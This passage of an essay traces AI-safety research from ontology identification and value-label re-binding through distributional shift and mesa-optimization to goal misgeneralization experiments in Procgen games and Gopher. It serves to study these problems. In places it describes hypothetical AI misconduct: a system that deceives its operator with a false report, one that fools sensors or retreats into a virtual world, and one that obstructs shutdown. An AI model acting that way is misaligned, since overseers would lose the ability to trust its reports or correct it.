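The problems are harder to tell apart once the new model allows finer distinctions. An atomic model without neutrons has one kind of carbon. After learning about neutrons, the system can distinguish carbon-14, which forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons. The old labels don't determine whether a crystal of carbon-14 counts as diamond, because nobody could have asked that question when the programmers wrote them.

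Yudkowsky compares rewriting a goal for a new model of the world to deciding whether a chimpanzee is a person. If "person" meant a whole human mind, and we now describe minds by their parts, we have to decide how much to care about a creature that has only some of those parts. He concludes that the rewriting can involve a value judgment as well as a technical translation.

The term "ontology identification problem" now covers several different problems. Yudkowsky distinguishes between not knowing what diamonds are ultimately made of and knowing this but being unable to find diamonds in the agent's model. *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (Pärnpuu, 2016), a philosophy thesis at the University of Tartu, argues more generally that the term is an umbrella for a wide range of problems. That seems right, and it matters here because only some of these problems are distinct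 from ambiguity.

### Re-reading the labels

As a workaround, Soares suggests that the system might use its methods for inferring a world-model from sense data to infer what the programmers had labelled. Whenever it found a better model, it would use that model to reinterpret the original training data and attach the labels to what it found there. Soares calls this re-binding the value labels.

The system would keep the camera image of the ring and its high rating, but discard the rule about type-6 objects. It would then use the nuclear model to describe the object in the image as a lattice of nuclei with six protons each. After repeating this for every image, the system would have a new training set that pairs the old ratings with the new descriptions, and could learn the goal again.

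It would then face the old difficulty that many goals fit the same examples. "Six protons" fits the relabelled examples, but so does "six protons and not eight neutrons", if the diamonds in the collection were all ordinary ones. "Whatever causes pictures like these" also fits, and would include a good piece of glass. As with the smiling figures, each further yes-or-no feature that a new model reveals and all the training cases share would double the number of possible goals. Re-reading the labels therefore gives the goal something to refer to again, but leaves many candidates for what that is.

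That is progress, because a system can at least ask about an ambiguity. Arbital recommends that the system ask the programmers rather than pursue a probabilistic mixture of the candidates, and notes that the problem now has the same structure as ambiguous training data. De Blanc's half-valued middle cell is such a mixture. An agent that noticed the two descriptions of the third cell could have asked which one mattered.

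Some parts of the ontology problem are harder to convert. The system must be able to identify what its new model finds in the image, and AIXI's programs provide no place to look that up. Re-binding also needs labels attached to real observations. If the programmers had rated hypothetical outcomes described only in atomic terms, there would be no image to reinterpret. To ask the programmers a question, the system must also find them in its new model. Yudkowsky imagines a system whose goal describes programmers as made of carbon atoms, but which can find only quantum fields in its universe.

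Soares thought the approach was promising but said that formalizing it would require new ideas. In particular, he wanted a better understanding of models with several levels. People rarely think of rings as atoms or nuclei, and a label someone gives a ring probably belongs at the level of rings.

### Would a good learner of intentions need this?

A commenter on the Arbital page doubted that the problem was real in this form, arguing that nobody would try to give a serious system its goal by pointing at objects in a fixed ontology. The system would have to learn what words such as "programmer" refer to from its perceptions, without already knowing what the world is like. The same mechanism could learn this again under a new physical theory. More likely, the system's beliefs about what "programmer" means would adjust along with its beliefs about physics.

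If that is right, the diamond example is misleading because diamond is so easy to define that we are tempted to write the goal down by hand, which causes the problem. A system that was good at working out what people intend would know that someone who asked for diamond before the discovery of the nucleus still wanted the same sparkling stones afterwards. The same skill would also resolve much of the ambiguity problem. Six months later, the commenter still considered the objection serious and reported that the philosopher Nick Bostrom had independently raised it.

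The main idea of the objection seems to me decisive against the hard-coded tool, though Soares had already partly addressed it, since re-binding the labels means running the original learning mechanism again. The disagreement is over how much remains to be done after that, and Soares had two reasons for caution on this point.

The first concerns the part of the world-model that represents the operator, from which the system would extract preferences. Early on, this might be as simple as a reward function. Later, the system represents the operator as a changing part of reality, made of cells, which are made of atoms, which arise from quantum fields. Rules for extracting preferences from the early representation may not work on the later one. A learner whose representation of the operator updates smoothly would avoid this, but someone has to build it that way.

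His other reason is a story about a friend who needs to go into hiding. The system can take the friend to safety, or it can abandon the friend somewhere dangerous, report that all is well, and use the resources it saved to improve the operator's life. An operator who trusts the report may prefer what they *observe* in the second case. To serve the operator's real preference, the system needs a goal that refers to the friend, not to the operator's observations. The commenter accepted that there was some real problem with getting agents to care about things in the world, but thought that changing ontologies were a very strange way to describe it.

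## How did the worry become one about distributional shift?

MIRI wrote its 2014 agenda for intelligent machines of any design. In 2016, Jessica Taylor and three colleagues there wrote another, on the assumption that future systems would be more powerful versions of existing machine-learning systems. In a talk published by MIRI, Taylor said she wasn't confident in this assumption but found it plausible enough to deserve attention. The assumption changed the vocabulary, because machine-learning researchers already had a name, distributional shift, for trouble outside the training data, and the old worry about examples now looked like the same problem.

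### One challenge under two names

Taylor's example in the talk is a classifier that learns to recognize cats from pictures of house cats and dogs, and is then shown a wild cat. People know from experience that wild cats are cats, but it may be impossible to infer this from the training pictures. We can describe this problem as either an inductive ambiguity, because the labels fit both "cat" and "house cat", or a distributional shift, because the training distribution contained no wild cats.

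Amodei and colleagues used the language of distributional shift in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which the MIRI agenda cites. They wanted to study practical safety problems experimentally in modern systems and picked five: harmful side effects, agents that seize control of their own reward, oversight when human feedback is expensive, safe exploration, and "robustness to distributional change". According to Taylor and colleagues' summary, designers can address the last problem by making realistic statistical assumptions under which the system will generalize correctly, or by building a system that detects novelty and then behaves conservatively, for instance by asking a human.

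A common statistical assumption, called covariate shift, is that some inputs become more frequent and others less, while the right answer for each stays the same. Let *p*(*x*) be how often an input *x* occurs in training and *q*(*x*) how often it occurs in use. The designers can then weight each training case by *q*(*x*)/*p*(*x*). If pictures taken in rain make up 10% of the training set but 50% of the pictures in use, each rainy training picture counts five times.

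This fails when *p*(*x*) is zero, because there is no training case to weight. In Taylor and colleagues' version of the tank story, the training pictures show Soviet tanks in sunshine and American tanks under cloud, so a Soviet tank under cloud is such an input. They want a classifier that can detect that its training data included no such picture and query the user about it. This is very close to detecting novelty and behaving conservatively, and they conclude that the two agendas share an underlying technical challenge.

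One small difference is that Amodei and colleagues treat "scalable oversight", the problem of supervising a system when feedback is expensive, as a separate topic. Taylor and colleagues include the task of spotting where the training data fail to specify the correct reward function in ambiguity identification.

The connection between the agendas is documented. Taylor and colleagues say they took the name of the problem from Soares and Fallenstein, and they cite Soares for the argument that value learners must anticipate such gaps. They also say conversations with Paul Christiano, who co-wrote *Concrete Problems*, inspired some of their topics.

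### Where ambiguity and shift come apart

The two problems differ in what can go wrong, but an engineer who wants a classifier to ask for help can reasonably call them the same.

If two goals agree on every training case but disagree on any other case, the training data are ambiguous between them. A distributional shift exposes this ambiguity only if cases on which the goals disagree start to occur. For the tank classifier, those cases are American tanks in bright pictures and Soviet tanks in dim ones. If the army moves to a different forest, but American tanks still appear only in dim pictures and Soviet tanks only in bright ones, the distribution has shifted, yet a classifier that recognizes brightness still gets every answer right.

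Distributional shift is also broader in one respect, because it covers failures that don't involve rival goals. If a cracked lens made the classifier guess at random, a researcher who measured only accuracy might record the same drop as for a classifier that had learned to detect sunshine.

New cases can also come from a system's own use, although the word "shift" suggests an outside source. Taylor and colleagues point out that the Soviets might learn of the classifier and disguise their tanks, much as spammers adapt to spam filters. In Soares's example, the system itself builds the animatronics that it rates highly. Such a system's plans could therefore take it far from the training data even if the world around it has changed little.

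### Sandwiches instead of diamonds

The 2016 agenda has eight headings, none of which is ontology identification: inductive ambiguity identification, robust human imitation, informed oversight, generalizable environmental goals, conservative concepts, impact measures, mild optimization and averting instrumental incentives.

Some of the old material reappears under other headings. "Conservative concepts", for example, covers the worry that a system will choose extreme cases, as in the example of the tiny animatronics. Taylor and colleagues imagine showing a system 10,000 screwdrivers and 10,000 other objects, then asking it to make a screwdriver. They want it to make a fairly average one, even though a tiny one might be cheaper and still fit the concept it had learned.

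Most of what remains of the ontology problem falls under "generalizable environmental goals", which covers how to make a system pursue a goal about the state of its environment when the training signal comes through its sensors. Suppose the goal is to put food in a room. The designers provide a camera, a scale and a person who presses a button when there is food. The resulting data fit the intended goal, but they also fit the goal of making all three respond as they would to food. A system could achieve the second goal by printing a picture of a sandwich, putting a rock of the right weight on the scale, and tricking the person.

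Like Soares, Taylor and colleagues doubt that better sensors are the answer. They would rather have the system rate states of its world-model. A person puts a real sandwich in the room while the system watches, and the designers note which state *G* the model then reports. They also need a function *φ* that reduces any state *s* to a short list of numbers. The rating is

*U*(*s*) = −‖*φ*(*s*) − *φ*(*G*)‖²,

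which is highest, at zero, when the numbers for *s* match those for the state with the sandwich.

The result now depends on *φ*. Suppose the designers choose it to help predict future observations. Call the state with a new real sandwich *A* and the state with the picture and the rock *B*. The sensors give the same readings in both, but if the system moved the camera, it would see a sandwich in *A* and paper in *B*. A *φ* that is good for prediction should therefore give *A* and *B* different numbers, so *U* can rate *A* higher.

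A more capable system might reach a state *C*, in which it has unplugged its sensors and connected itself to a virtual world that behaves exactly as *A* would, whatever the system does next. No future observation can distinguish *C* from *A*, so a *φ* chosen only for prediction may give both the same numbers.

Taylor and colleagues suggest also taking the past into account. Just before the system enters the virtual world, it could still turn back and see that there is no sandwich, so the numbers for that moment should be far from those for *A*. If the designers also require that *φ* never change much in a single step, *C* must stay close to the state before it and therefore far from *A*. For instance, if the earlier state is at distance 10 from *A* and one step can change the numbers by at most 1, *C* is at least 9 away from *A*.

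This argument applies only to the first moment in the virtual world. The limit on step size doesn't seem to stop *φ* from drifting over the next nine steps until it reaches the numbers for *A*. Taylor and colleagues present the idea as worth exploring, and say it still needs formalizing and testing.

The proposal keeps the ontology problem's requirement that a goal refer to something in the world-model and not merely to sensor readings, but it does not address a change of model. The function *φ* takes states of a particular kind as input, and *G* is one of those states. If the system replaced its model, as when nuclear physics replaced atoms in the diamond example, the designers would have to find both *φ* and *G* again. They could perhaps replay the recording of the person with the sandwich, see what state the new model produces, and learn a new *φ*. That would resemble Soares's re-binding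 of value labels, but the agenda does not propose it.

### An objective that nobody wrote down

In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues shifted the question from what the training data specify to what objective the trained system acquires. They call the learning algorithm the *base optimizer*, and the measure it uses to select among systems, such as expected reward, the *base objective*. If the trained network itself searches through plans, they call it a *mesa-optimizer*, because "mesa" was proposed as the opposite of "meta". The standard it uses to compare plans is its *mesa-objective*.

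The mesa-objective is whatever objective the learning algorithm happened to find that led to good performance in training, not one a programmer wrote. Hubinger and colleagues compare this to evolution, which selected humans for genetic fitness but produced brains that care about other things. People who choose not to have children, for example, can do well by their own standards while having very low genetic fitness. Hubinger and colleagues don't expect the analogy to survive intense scrutiny, and use it mainly to show that selection can produce an optimizer whose objective differs from the one it was selected for.

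A system can then miss the intended goal in two ways. The base objective may differ from what the programmers intended, or the mesa-objective may differ from the base objective. Hubinger and colleagues call closing the first gap *outer alignment* and closing the second *inner alignment*. They call a system *pseudo-aligned* if its mesa-objective agrees with the base objective on past training data but not reliably elsewhere.

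They illustrate this with an agent that learns to navigate mazes in which every door happens to be red. The base objective is *O*_base = 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise. During training, this is equivalent to *O*_alt = 1 for reaching something red and 0 otherwise. In new mazes where the doors are blue and some red objects aren't doors, the agent might go reliably to the blue doors or just as reliably to the red objects. In the second case, they write, "its capabilities might generalize while its objective does not".

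As in Soares's example of the smiling figures, two rules agree on every training case. But Soares's programmers supplied only labelled examples, whereas here the programmers wrote a reward function that gives the right answer for a blue door. No blue door ever appeared in training, so the function never returned a reward for one. Only the part of the specification that training used is therefore ambiguous, and writing a better function wouldn't help.

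Red things and doors went together only because of how someone happened to paint the mazes. The connection between a proxy and the base objective can also be causal in what Hubinger and colleagues call *proxy alignment*, a form of pseudo-alignment in which the system pursues a proxy for the base objective. In their example, a cleaning robot might have the objective of sweeping dusty floors, with clean floors as a side effect. This scores well in training, but if the robot could later scatter the dust again, it would do so to keep sweeping. Or its objective might be to collect dust, with cleaning the floor as a means. That robot might later find more to collect in the soil of a potted plant.

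The designers could break the link between red and doors by repainting some doors, but the link between sweeping and cleanliness is harder to break because it holds in almost any ordinary room. To expose the proxy, they would have to think of giving the robot a chance to make a mess.

The argument was theoretical, and Hubinger and colleagues wrote that the conditions under which training produces mesa-optimizers were very poorly understood. They also wanted to drop an earlier name, "optimization daemons", which came from discussions of humans and evolution and made the systems sound too much like people.

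### Two failures with the same score

Suppose we train two agents in the red-door mazes, then test them in mazes with blue doors. One blunders into walls, while the other goes straight to a red vase. Neither reaches a door, so both score zero. A researcher who measures robustness by how far the score falls would record no difference between them.

Vladimir Mikulik, one of Hubinger's co-authors, drew the distinction in a short Alignment Forum note, *2-D Robustness* (2019). He proposed treating robustness as two-dimensional, with one dimension for whether a system's capabilities survive in a new situation and another for whether its objective remains aligned. The agent at the wall has lost its skill, while the agent at the vase has kept its skill but has an objective that no longer matches the one its designers used in training.

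Once robustness is split into two dimensions, more of it is no longer always better. If a system has the wrong objective, its designers may prefer it to become confused in unfamiliar surroundings rather than stay competent. Mikulik thought the competent failure was generally more dangerous, since a sufficiently capable agent might, for example, obstruct attempts to shut it down.

He admitted that there was no obvious way to measure either dimension. The mazes show why this is hard. To tell the two agents apart, researchers have to count something besides doors, but they would only think to count red objects if they already suspected that the agent might be pursuing them. If the agent had a stranger objective, it could just look confused.

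Of the changes between 2016 and 2021, Mikulik's distinction probably mattered most for the experiments. Amodei and colleagues had grouped every kind of failure in new situations under distributional change. Mikulik separated out the failures in which the system still acts competently, which gave experimenters something specific to look for.

### What to call it

The term "inner alignment" originally applied only to mesa-optimizers, because only a mesa-optimizer has a mesa-objective. Behaviour alone doesn't show whether an agent is a mesa-optimizer, so an experimenter who watches an agent run past a door to reach a vase can't tell whether this is an inner alignment failure in the original sense.

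Hubinger tried to sort out these terms in *Clarifying inner alignment terminology* (2020). He used "objective robustness" for whether the goal an agent appears to pursue stays in line with its base objective, and "capability robustness" for whether the agent remains good at pursuing that goal. He kept the narrower meaning of "inner alignment", which concerns the mesa-objectives of mesa-optimizers. Under these definitions, solving inner alignment is a way to get objective robustness in systems that search.

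Others used the terms more loosely. In 2021, Rohin Shah's AI alignment newsletter listed "objective robustness", "inner alignment" and "mesa optimization", separated by slashes, as things its readers had seen before. The link for "objective robustness" went to the newsletter's issue on Mikulik's note.

The game experiments prompted that entry. Jack Koch (username jbkjr) and Langosco presented them on the Alignment Forum on 23 June 2021, in *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*. They too joined "objective robustness" and "inner alignment" with a slash, and added an aside about the terminology. In a companion discussion, they described two approaches. The first is to look for a system's objective and check whether it is the right one. The second is to study how the system's behaviour will generalize, without assuming that it contains a clear objective.

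The dispute was partly about words, but it affected what researchers could conclude from an experiment. When a toy agent ran to the wrong place, people who took the first approach learned only how it behaved, while people who took the second had already seen the failure they cared about.

Koch, Langosco and colleagues acknowledged that many in this audience might find their results obvious. They hoped that their agents could illustrate failures of objective robustness, as an agent in the boat-racing game CoastRunners had illustrated misspecified rewards. That agent scored higher by circling to hit the same targets repeatedly than it would have by finishing the race.

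The machine-learning conference ICML lists the same work under its original title, *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Langosco di Langosco and Sharkey. The listing includes the claim that the work gave the "first explicit empirical demonstrations" of such failures. The abstract published in 2022 describes the failure in almost exactly the same words, but uses "goal" instead of "objective" and "goal misgeneralization" instead of "objective robustness failures".

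The preprint's list of limitations included the possibility that a better set of categories might replace the distinction between objective robustness and capability robustness. The distinction survived, and only the name changed. The new name has a practical advantage because it refers directly to the failure, while "objective robustness" refers to a property that the agents lacked.

Meanwhile, the meaning of "inner alignment" broadened. Shah and colleagues distinguish the objective designers intend, the one they use to build the system, and the one that best describes what the system does. They call a difference between the last two "inner misalignment" or goal misgeneralization. Under this 2022 usage, an agent with no internal search process can be inner-misaligned, which the 2019 definition did not allow.

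### The same failure in ordinary classifiers

Researchers with no particular interest in artificial agents were describing much the same thing. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), Robert Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to distinguish pictures of stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the researchers moved the shapes, they found that the network had learned to classify them by position.

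"Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" defines a shortcut as a rule that works on the standard test but fails under more demanding conditions. Its experiment with stars and moons has the same structure as the tank story, but is a better example because it certainly took place.

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), Alexander D'Amour and colleagues trained the same kind of network repeatedly, changing only incidental choices such as the random seed, which sets the starting values of the parameters. The networks did about equally well on ordinary test data, but their performance differed more under changed conditions, such as when they classified eye images from a type of camera that was absent from training. The data and the training method had not determined which of several rules a network would learn, and the usual test did not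 show which one it had learned.

This is directly relevant to Soares's concern that a test set may have the same gaps as the training set. But like the insect classifier, these networks only give wrong labels and do not pursue anything. Shah and colleagues still place goal misgeneralization in the same family of problems. They treat "distributional shift", "underspecification" and "spurious correlations" as descriptions of a broader robustness problem, and use "goal misgeneralization" only when the system's behaviour stays coherent.

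The 2021 preprint reached the idea of ambiguity differently, through inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to work out what reward an agent is pursuing from its behaviour. Researchers in that field had known since 2000 that many rewards can fit the same behaviour. Some differences between these rewards are harmless. Doubling every reward, for example, doesn't change which action is best. Other differences do change which action is best, but only in situations no one has observed, so watching the agent in a different environment can help to tell the rewards apart.

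In the preprint, the agent is instead the one with incomplete evidence, because its history of actions and rewards fits several reward functions that would lead to different behaviour elsewhere. This almost exactly matches MIRI's description of inductive ambiguity, but the preprint's sources for the idea are papers on inverse reinforcement learning.

### Who cites whom

The reference lists show how much of this came from earlier work. The game paper has two reference lists because the 2022 version added a good deal to the 2021 preprint.

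| Earlier work | Game paper, 2021 | Game paper, 2022 | Shah and colleagues, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| de Blanc on ontological crises | no | no | no |
| Soares and Fallenstein's agenda | no | no | no |
| Soares on value learning and on world-models | no | no | no |
| Taylor and colleagues | no | no | no |
| Amodei and colleagues | yes | yes | yes |
| Hubinger and colleagues | yes | yes | yes |
| Mikulik | yes | yes | no |
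| Geirhos and colleagues | no | yes | no |
| D'Amour and colleagues | no | yes | yes |

The experimenters were familiar with some of MIRI's work. The 2022 version of the game paper cites a 2015 paper on corrigibility by Soares and others, a 2017 post by Taylor on the motivations for some of MIRI's research, and Yudkowsky's Arbital page on optimization daemons. They could have read the reports on value learning without citing them, so the gaps in the table show only that nobody acknowledged an influence.

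The best-documented link from MIRI to the games is research on learned optimization. MIRI supported Hubinger and colleagues' work on this topic, which both versions of the game paper cite. Both versions also acknowledge guidance from Hubinger and Rohin Shah throughout the project.

The route from ambiguous examples is less direct. MIRI researchers said in 2016 that their problem and that of Amodei and colleagues were fundamentally the same. All three later reference lists include Amodei and colleagues, and Shah and colleagues cite them specifically for distributional shift. But the 2016 statement doesn't show that Amodei and colleagues got their problem from Soares, and machine-learning researchers had been studying changes in distribution for years before either agenda. The animatronics closely resemble the red vase, but the documents do not establish that one led to the other.

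There is no visible route for changing world-models, not even an indirect one of this kind. The 2016 agenda left out the replacement of one model by another, and the red-door maze doesn't include it either. The doors change colour, but the agent doesn't have to describe the maze in new terms.

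## What did the 2021 and 2022 experiments find?

The maze with red doors was imaginary. To test whether a real agent would behave that way, experimenters needed one that stayed competent in unfamiliar surroundings, because if an agent fails at everything in a new level, they can't tell what it was trying to reach. Langosco and colleagues found suitable games in Procgen, a collection that another group had designed to reward general skill.

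### Games that punish memorizing

In many older video-game tests, an agent meets almost the same scenes on every attempt, so it may score well just by memorizing a route. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) introduced Procgen, a set of 16 simple games, to prevent this. A program generates each game's levels, choosing the layout, the artwork, and where and when other characters appear. The agent sees a colour picture 64 pixels square and picks one of 15 actions.

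Cobbe and colleagues showed how misleading the older kind of test can be. They trained agents on a fixed sequence of levels, and in most games the agents became good at the first several. Testing them on randomly chosen levels showed that they had learned almost nothing about the game in general. Training on a wider variety of levels fixed this, but it took many levels. Agents trained on only a few hundred usually did much worse on new levels than on their training levels, and closing that gap could take as many as 10,000.

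Langosco and colleagues generally trained their agents on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps. The agents could handle layouts they had never seen, so memorized routes probably don't explain their failures when the researchers altered the games.

However, Cobbe and colleagues drew Procgen's training and test levels from the same generator, so whatever the generator keeps fixed is the same in both. In CoinRun, the generator varies the obstacles and enemies but always puts the coin at the right-hand end. An agent could learn either to get the coin or to go right, and 100,000 such levels would not distinguish these goals any better than ten would. Soares had warned in 2015 that a test environment would probably have the same gaps as the training set.

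Langosco and colleagues built four experiments from three of the games. In each experiment, the agent could earn about the same reward during training by pursuing either of two goals. The researchers then changed the levels to introduce the shift and observed the agent without training it further.

| Game | Regularity in training | Goals left open | Change at test |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | The coin is at the right-hand end | Get the coin, or go right | The coin is in a random place |
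| Maze with cheese | The cheese is in the top right corner | Reach the cheese, or reach the corner | The cheese is in a random place |
| Maze with a coloured shape | The target is a yellow line | Reach the line, or reach the yellow object | There is a red line and a yellow gem |
| Keys and chests | There are twice as many chests as keys | Open chests, or collect keys | There are twice as many keys as chests |

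### Running past the coin

A CoinRun agent starts at the left of the level and has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. Touching the coin ends the level and earns a reward of 10, the only reward in the game.

After the researchers moved the coin, the agent still coped with the obstacles and enemies, but it generally went past the coin to the end of the level. It sometimes hit the coin by accident, and Langosco and colleagues used an invisible coin to estimate how often this would happen. The agent missed the visible coin less often than this baseline, so it may not have ignored the coin completely. The researchers give these rates only in a chart.

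Shah and colleagues, at DeepMind, repeated the experiment with a different learning algorithm and a network that had some memory. They averaged results over ten training runs, each tested for 1,000 episodes. Their agents earned almost the same reward whether or not the coin was visible, which suggests that the agents touched the coin only by chance. Langosco's team also tested a CoinRun agent that other researchers had trained and published, and it ran past the coin too. The behaviour evidently didn't depend on a single training run or one team's code.

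The team's slides on *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* include a capability failure in the same game for comparison. The researchers changed the contrast of the agent's image of the game. An agent that can't interpret the screen also misses the coin, but it doesn't appear to be heading for the end of the level.

### How many random coins does it take?

Langosco and colleagues tested how stable the failure was by training more agents with the coin placed randomly in 1%, 2%, 5% or 10% of the training levels. At 2%, the agents were already much better at going for the coin, and they improved further as the percentage rose. One early reader of the 2021 chart interpreted it as showing that randomizing the coin in 2% of levels cut the failure rate to about a third of the original.

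This effect is surprisingly strong. With random coins in 2% of levels, an agent that always survives and always goes right still collects the coin in at least 98% of levels, so its average reward is at least 9.8 out of a possible 10. Apparently the remaining difference of at most 0.2 was enough for the agent to mostly learn to pursue the coin. Logically, a single misplaced coin shows that "go right" is not the rule, but training adjusts a network gradually and doesn't eliminate hypotheses, so one might have expected a rule that works 98% of the time to survive.

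The same reader noticed that agents died or got stuck more often as the share of randomly placed coins rose, possibly because searching for a coin is harder than running to the right.

Shah and colleagues varied the coin's position less drastically. They trained an agent with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level, and it then went for coins wherever they were placed. So the training levels didn't have to cover every position, as long as they separated the coin from the end wall. The experimenters knew which feature to vary, but Soares was worried about features that nobody thinks of varying. The CoinRun results show only that the problem can be easy to fix once someone has identified the feature.

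### The critic wanted the wall

The critic estimates how valuable each situation is, which makes it the component of these networks closest to the rating part of Soares's imagined machine. Langosco and colleagues therefore checked whether the critic, at least, had learned to assign value to the coin.

The researchers collected 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a visible coin, and averaged the critic's value estimates. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. The critic had apparently learned to assign high value to being at the end wall.

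Langosco and colleagues then made the end wall permeable. The critic's estimate peaked when the agent was just to the left of the wall, where the coin had usually been in training. The agent kept going right in all 114 cases in which it reached the wall, whereas an agent with the same goal as the critic would have stayed just to the left of the wall or come back after passing through. They conclude that the designers intended "get the coin", the critic learned "get to the wall", and the policy learned "go right". They call the policy's goal a "non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy".

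Someone trying to infer the agent's goal from the critic's value estimates alone would have wrongly predicted that the agent would stop at the wall. That mistake couldn't arise in Soares's design, where the ratings determine the action. Here the critic shapes the policy during training, but the policy doesn't use the critic's estimates to choose a move.

"Go right" may still overstate what the agent learned. During training, touching the coin always ended the level before the agent could go any further, so nothing taught it to stop at a wall. It may have learned little more than a habit of pressing one button while avoiding danger. Langosco and colleagues accept that other descriptions could fit the behaviour in the main experiment, such as heading for a tall, left-facing wall, and they ran the permeable-wall test partly to rule that one out.

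### A corner, a colour and too many keys

The maze results had the same pattern. When the researchers moved the cheese, the mouse found its way through unfamiliar mazes to the top right corner and ignored the cheese. Again, *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives no single rate for this behavior.

Diversity helped less in the maze than in CoinRun. The researchers trained agents with the cheese placed randomly within a region around the corner, and varied the region's size from 1 to 16. Performance on fully random mazes improved as the region grew, but the agents kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large. Langosco and colleagues found this somewhat surprising, since the corner was by then an imperfect proxy. DeepMind's CoinRun agents had needed only the last fifth of the level. The games, learning algorithms and networks all differ, so we can't say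 which difference explains the gap, but the 2% figure clearly doesn't carry over to other games.

In the third experiment, the target was in a random place from the start, so the agent had no fixed position to learn. The agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line, then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the yellow gem 89% of the time in 102 trials, excluding those where the only route to the gem crossed the red line. In the 2021 preprint by Koch, Langosco and colleagues, the agent learned to reach a yellow gem and then chose a yellow star over a red gem, though it occasionally got stuck in a corner.

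Langosco and colleagues say this choice is goal misgeneralization if the designers wanted an agent that collects lines, but it isn't wrong in itself. A reward for touching yellow lines doesn't determine whether "yellow" or "line" matters, just as Soares's labels didn't determine whether "smiling" or "has a brain" mattered.

Keys and chests is a maze in which the agent uses up one key to open each chest, and only opening a chest earns a reward. Matthew Barnett proposed the idea on the Alignment Forum in 2019. Suppose a training level has four keys and eight chests. Every key is worth fetching because each one can open a chest. If a test level has eight keys and four chests, four of the keys are useless.

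The trained agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest. It occasionally tried to reach the keys displayed in the corner of the screen, which only show what it is already carrying, and spent the rest of the episode there with chests still unopened. This is good evidence that the agent was drawn to the sight of keys and wasn't just being cautious about running out.

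The agent does open chests, so the usual failure here is milder than in CoinRun and mainly causes delay. The training method multiplies a reward's value by 0.999 for every step the agent waits, so a detour of 100 steps makes a chest worth about 10% less. The average reward on the many-keys levels was much lower than in training, but Langosco and colleagues don't report how often the agent went after keys it didn't need.

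This is also the only one of the four games in which the proxy was imperfect from the start, since an agent that only collected keys would have scored zero. The researchers suggest that the agent may have learned to value keys because it encountered them more often than it earned rewards, which made them easier to learn from.

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), a later group rebuilt two of these games, the cheese in the corner and the keys and chests, and added one in which the cheese usually sits on a dish. The paper varies the share of training levels that distinguish the two goals. It scores each agent on such levels for both the intended goal and the proxy. The researchers never used the proxy score in training. Agents that did badly on the intended goal tended to do well on the proxy. This is stronger evidence of competent failure than a video of an agent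 going the wrong way, because the proxy score measures how well the agent pursued the wrong goal.

The agents also did well on ordinary levels, where both goals lead to the same behaviour, except for agents trained only on many-keys levels. These did less well when keys were scarce because they had never seen such a level, so closing the old gap in their training had created a new one.

### A misleading partner and a needless question

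Shah and colleagues wanted examples from outside these games, and they took one from an agent that other researchers had built for another purpose. The agent had to move through a three-dimensional world full of obstacles and visit coloured spheres in an order that changed each episode. It got a reward for each correct visit and a penalty for each incorrect one. During training, a partner controlled by a simple program sometimes visited the spheres in the right order. The agent learned to follow this partner and to remember the order after the partner had gone.

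That left two possible goals, visiting the spheres in the right order or following the partner. Shah and colleagues introduced the shift by replacing the partner with an "anti-expert", which always goes to a wrong sphere next. The agent followed it around the whole course and was penalized repeatedly. It scored far lower than an agent moving at random, which would usually have scored 0 or 1.

The agent could see its past rewards, so it had the information it needed to notice the mistake and start exploring. Its training had never required it to do this, because its partner had never been wrong. When the researchers instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and lost much less reward. Mikulik's argument that a competent failure is generally worse than a confused one holds in this small environment.

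Their language-model example used no reward and did not change the model's parameters. They prompted Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters, with ten worked examples of a computer system evaluating expressions such as *j* + *o* − 6. Each expression had exactly two unknowns, and the system asked the user for their values before giving the answer.

The examples therefore fit both the goal of asking for whatever values are missing and the goal of asking at least one question before answering. The researchers tested Gopher on 100 randomly generated prompts for each number of unknowns from zero to three. Gopher asked the right number of questions when there were one or three unknowns. Given 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?" and answered 8 only after being told.

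The prompt also contained an explicit instruction to give the value once all the variables were known, but the model followed the pattern of the examples instead. The result is harmless, but it extends the finding to a system that had never been trained on this task by reward. Gopher's arithmetic was also imperfect; in one transcript it was told that *u* is −4 and gave −4 as the value of 6 + *u*. The case for calling this a failure of goal rather than skill rests on how regularly the model asked needless questions.

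A possible example from a deployed system is less clear. OpenAI trained InstructGPT on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless, yet it gave detailed advice when someone asked how to steal from a grocery store. Shah and colleagues speculate that most training questions were innocent, so the training was consistent with both "be informative" and "be informative unless that would do harm". If so, the question about stealing was the distributional shift. But the raters were told to put helpfulness first, so they may have preferred the harmful answer, in which case the fault was in the specification. One of InstructGPT's developers guessed that the ratings of such answers were noisy, and Shah and colleagues do not settle which explanation is right.

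### Agents that change their own surroundings

In each of these cases, someone other than the agent introduced the shift, whereas Soares's system built the animatronics itself. Shah and colleagues made two small games in which the agent's own success causes at least part of the shift.

In one experiment, an agent on a grid earns a point for each apple and loses a point whenever a monster catches it. It can pick up shields, each of which destroys one monster. The researchers trained agents on 25-step episodes, during which monsters are almost always around and shields are more urgent than apples. The behaviour this rewards fits both "collect shields while there are monsters" and "always put shields first". The researchers then tested the agents for 200 steps. The longer episode caused part of the distributional shift, and the agents caused the rest by destroying all the monsters. Afterwards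 they kept collecting useless shields and ate fewer apples than agents trained on 200-step episodes.

The failure was partial, in that the agents ended up somewhere between the two goals and collected fewer shields than they would have if shields had been their only goal. The training data also distinguished the two goals, since the agents had received points for eating apples and never for picking up a shield. As with keys and chests, the wrong goal only had to do well enough in training and didn't have to fit every case perfectly.

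The other game has no separate test at all. An agent earns a point for each tree it chops down, and it keeps learning in a single run that never restarts. The chance that a new tree appears depends on *n*, the number of trees still standing:

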